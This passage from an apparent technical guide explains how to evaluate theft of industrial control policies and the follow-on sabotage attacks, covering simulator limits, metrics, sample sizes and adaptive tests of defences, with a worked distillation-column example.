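where k is 0.7 for the victim and 1.1 for the copy. For both values, x oscillates, and the size of the oscillation changes by a factor of √k at each step. Under the victim, it shrinks by about 16% per step. Under the copy, it grows by about 5% per step and is over 100 times larger after 100 steps. The simulator without the delay would have ranked the two controllers the wrong way round.

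The opposite mistake is also possible, because friction in a real valve or a built-in limit could stop an oscillation that grows in the simulator. The simulator may also leave out sensor drift and faults. If the owner takes the "real" state distribution from simulated runs, the attacker's estimate of it may look more or less accurate than it would if compared with the plant's records.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats real runs as the gold standard but notes that doing many of them is costly. A cheaper check is to send the copy the live plant's readings without connecting it to the valves, and compare its actions with the victim's. This measures fidelity on real states but not return, because the copy never affects the plant. Few owners would let a stolen copy run a real column, so for many plants the return will be estimated only in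 simulation.

### What each measure misses

No single measure covers both theft and sabotage, and some describe only how well the attack is progressing.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | Average gap between the copy's and the victim's actions over a stated set of states | Whether errors build up or affect the few actions that matter |
| Return ratio | Copy's average return divided by the victim's, after subtracting any floor | Rare disasters, and whether the two policies act alike |
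| KL divergence | How far the attacker's estimated state distribution is from the real one | Whether the copy learned the right actions |
| Safety-limit violations | Share of episodes in which the plant crosses a limit | Near misses, and conditions outside the test |
| Transfer success | Share of altered readings that mislead the copy and also mislead the victim | How much damage the wrong actions cause |
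| Queries to a given return | Fewest queries with which the copies reach a chosen return ratio | Computing costs, and whether the attacker would know when to stop |

Action error means little unless the report identifies the states on which it was measured. The report should also give the error for each actuator separately, because an average over a steam valve and a drain valve could hide a serious error in one of them.

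KL divergence applies only to attacks that estimate the state distribution. If both distributions are normal, the divergence for one reading is

D = ln(σₐ/σᵥ) + (σᵥ² + (μᵥ − μₐ)²)/(2σₐ²) − ½

where μᵥ and σᵥ are the real mean and standard deviation, and μₐ and σₐ are the attacker's estimates. If a temperature has a mean of 78 °C and a standard deviation of 2, and the attacker estimates 80 and 4, D is 0.44. The report should say whether it adds or averages these values over the readings.

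Zhuang fitted the reference distribution to a million states from the victim's runs, using one bell curve per reading. Such a fit can't represent a column that alternates between two operating levels, so a low divergence from it would give false confidence in the estimate's accuracy.

Transfer success depends heavily on how much the attacker may alter a reading. Oliynyk and colleagues found 12 papers that reported transfer success for image classifiers, but the maximum change allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, so the scores aren't comparable. For a plant, the tester could set the limit in physical units, such as 0.5 °C, and relate it to the sensor's normal error.

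Testing an attack on the copy is a poor substitute for testing it on the victim. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) reports that the strongest earlier attack in its comparison caused failures in only 37.5% of cases on average when transferred to other robot models. The paper attributes this low rate to attacks that fit the surrogate model too closely.

The tester should also prepare the same attack on a policy that has never imitated the victim, and try random changes of the same size. If either works just as well, the theft hasn't made sabotage easier. Lost return and the number of safety-limit violations are the most useful results to compare.

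The number of queries needed to reach a given return can often be reported only as a range. With Stealthy Imitation, for example, the average return of the Hopper copies passed 80% of the victim's between 2 million and 5 million queries. The HalfCheetah average never reached 80%, so its result is "more than 50 million".

### A worked case

Suppose a company hosts a policy for a distillation column and tests it against an intruder who can make 1 million queries. Each simulated episode has 50 steps. The reward at each step is −1 if the liquid level is too far from its target and 0 otherwise, so the lowest possible return is −50. The company's policy averages −5 and the intruder's copy averages −14 over eight episodes.

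The return ratio is

(−14 − (−50)) / (−5 − (−50)) = 36/45 = 0.80

Dividing −14 by −5 gives 2.8, which would make the copy look almost three times as good as the victim. A copy that failed at every step would score even higher, at 10. Subtracting the floor from both numbers before dividing avoids this problem.

The report should give the returns themselves as well as the ratio, so that readers can compare the copy with simple strategies. If leaving both valves in a fixed position returns −30, that strategy has a ratio of 20/45 = 0.44 without any theft. The copy has then covered 16 of the 25 points between that strategy and the victim, or 64%.

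The average can also hide one very bad episode. The copy might have returned −14 in every episode, or −9 in seven episodes and −49 in the eighth. The ratio is 0.80 in both cases, but a plant owner would not consider the two copies equally safe.

Eight episodes don't determine the average very precisely either. For the uneven set of returns, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −26 to −2. If the victim's average is exactly −5, the return ratio could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.06. This interval is itself rough, because the usual formula works poorly for so few, very uneven results.

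### How many episodes are enough?

Suppose the column never flooded or ran dry in those eight episodes. If the true chance of such a failure is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of eight clean episodes is (1 − p)⁸. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31

If a copy completes eight test episodes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 31% at 95% confidence, because a copy that fails in 31% of episodes would pass all eight one time in 20.

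For larger tests, the limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of clean episodes. The limit falls just below 1% after 299 clean episodes and reaches 0.1% after about 3,000. One failure in 300 episodes raises it to about 1.6%.

These figures are one-sided limits. Other methods give slightly different answers, so the report should state which one it uses. *Physical AI* uses a two-sided interval and finds that 20 successes in 20 trials allow a true success rate as low as 83.2%, or a failure rate of up to 16.8%, compared with 13.9% for the one-sided method. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which runs from 0 to 28% for an event that never occurs in ten trials.

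Estimating a success rate also takes many trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, puts the uncertainty after ten episodes at about ±30 percentage points when the true rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task for detailed comparisons, which still leaves an uncertainty of about ±10 points.

A tester can compare the victim and the copy in fewer runs by starting both from the same states. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rates under conventional assumptions. Sequential tests can save more runs by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* describes one that needed up to 32% fewer trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to measures other than success or failure, so it suits returns. The tester has to set the stopping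 rule in advance, because stopping as soon as an ordinary test looks favourable makes false findings more likely.

The calculations assume independent episodes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robot tasks, warns that jobs within one continuous run depend on the state left by earlier jobs. The tester should therefore count runs instead of jobs, or allow for the dependence in the calculations. Similarly, 300 consecutive minutes on one column shouldn't be counted as 300 independent tests.

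The tester also needs several copies, because two attacks with different random seeds can produce copies of different quality. Running one copy for 300 episodes gives a good estimate of that copy's quality but little information about what the next attack would produce. Training five copies and running each for 60 episodes shows the variation better, but 60 episodes without a failure are too few to establish that any one copy's failure rate is below 1%. Testing only in normal conditions also can't show how a copy responds to a sensor fault, however many episodes are run.

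### Testing the defences

Evaluators should test each defence against the original attack and against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works but not its secret keys. Oliynyk and colleagues note that testing against adaptive attackers is already standard in research on adversarial examples. A mild defence may not stop even the original attack. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber tried two defences that changed about 1% of the victims' answers, and in most cases the copies' performance fell by no more than 1%.

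*ADAGE* (2025) reports an adaptive test. The defence adds noise to the answers of models that analyse graph data, and an attacker who knows about the defence repeats each query and averages the answers. Fewer than 200 repetitions made little difference, while 1,000 improved the copy. Even with 2,000, the copy was worse than a copy of an undefended model, and the attacker had to pay for every repetition.

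*D-ADD* (2025) tests a defence for image classifiers against an attacker who hides unsuitable pictures among a few genuine ones. It compares a copy trained on all the classifier's answers with one trained only on its answers to the genuine pictures. The additional pictures improve the copy when there is no defence, but with the defence they make it worse than the copy trained on the genuine pictures alone. A plant owner could use the same comparison to test a controller's defence against a thief who adds made-up states to a short leaked recording.

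The protected controller then has to run the simulated plant through normal operation, large disturbances and sensor faults, because random answers outside the valid range could endanger a live plant. Continuing the hypothetical case, suppose the company tests such a defence and gets these results:

| | No defence | With random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Return ratio, original attack | 0.80 | 0.05 |
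| Return ratio, informed attacker | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Protected controller: violations in 300 normal episodes | 0 | 0 |
| Protected controller: violations in 300 episodes with a sensor fault | 3 | 41 |

If the company tested this defence only against the original attack and in normal operation, it would look nearly perfect. The other two tests show that it barely hinders an informed thief and makes sensor faults much more dangerous. The company should not put it on a live controller, but might still use it on a test interface that can't move a valve.

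### Reporting the result

The report should describe each attacker, each attack and all the queries it used, and give each copy's results as well as the averages. It should also state the simulator's known limitations and the policy's version, because a retrained policy may need a new test.

Oliynyk and colleagues encourage researchers to publish negative results so that others don't repeat failed experiments. A failed attack is useful evidence for a controller's owner only if the report shows how hard the tester tried. "Stealthy Imitation failed with 10,000 queries" is much weaker evidence than "five attacks failed with 10 million queries, including one that started from the real state distribution".

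They also recommend publishing the code but acknowledge that doing so can help thieves. A vendor could give the plant's operator the full results, including those from tests with sensor faults, and publish only the methods and summary figures. The operator needs the fault results before the vendor switches on a defence.
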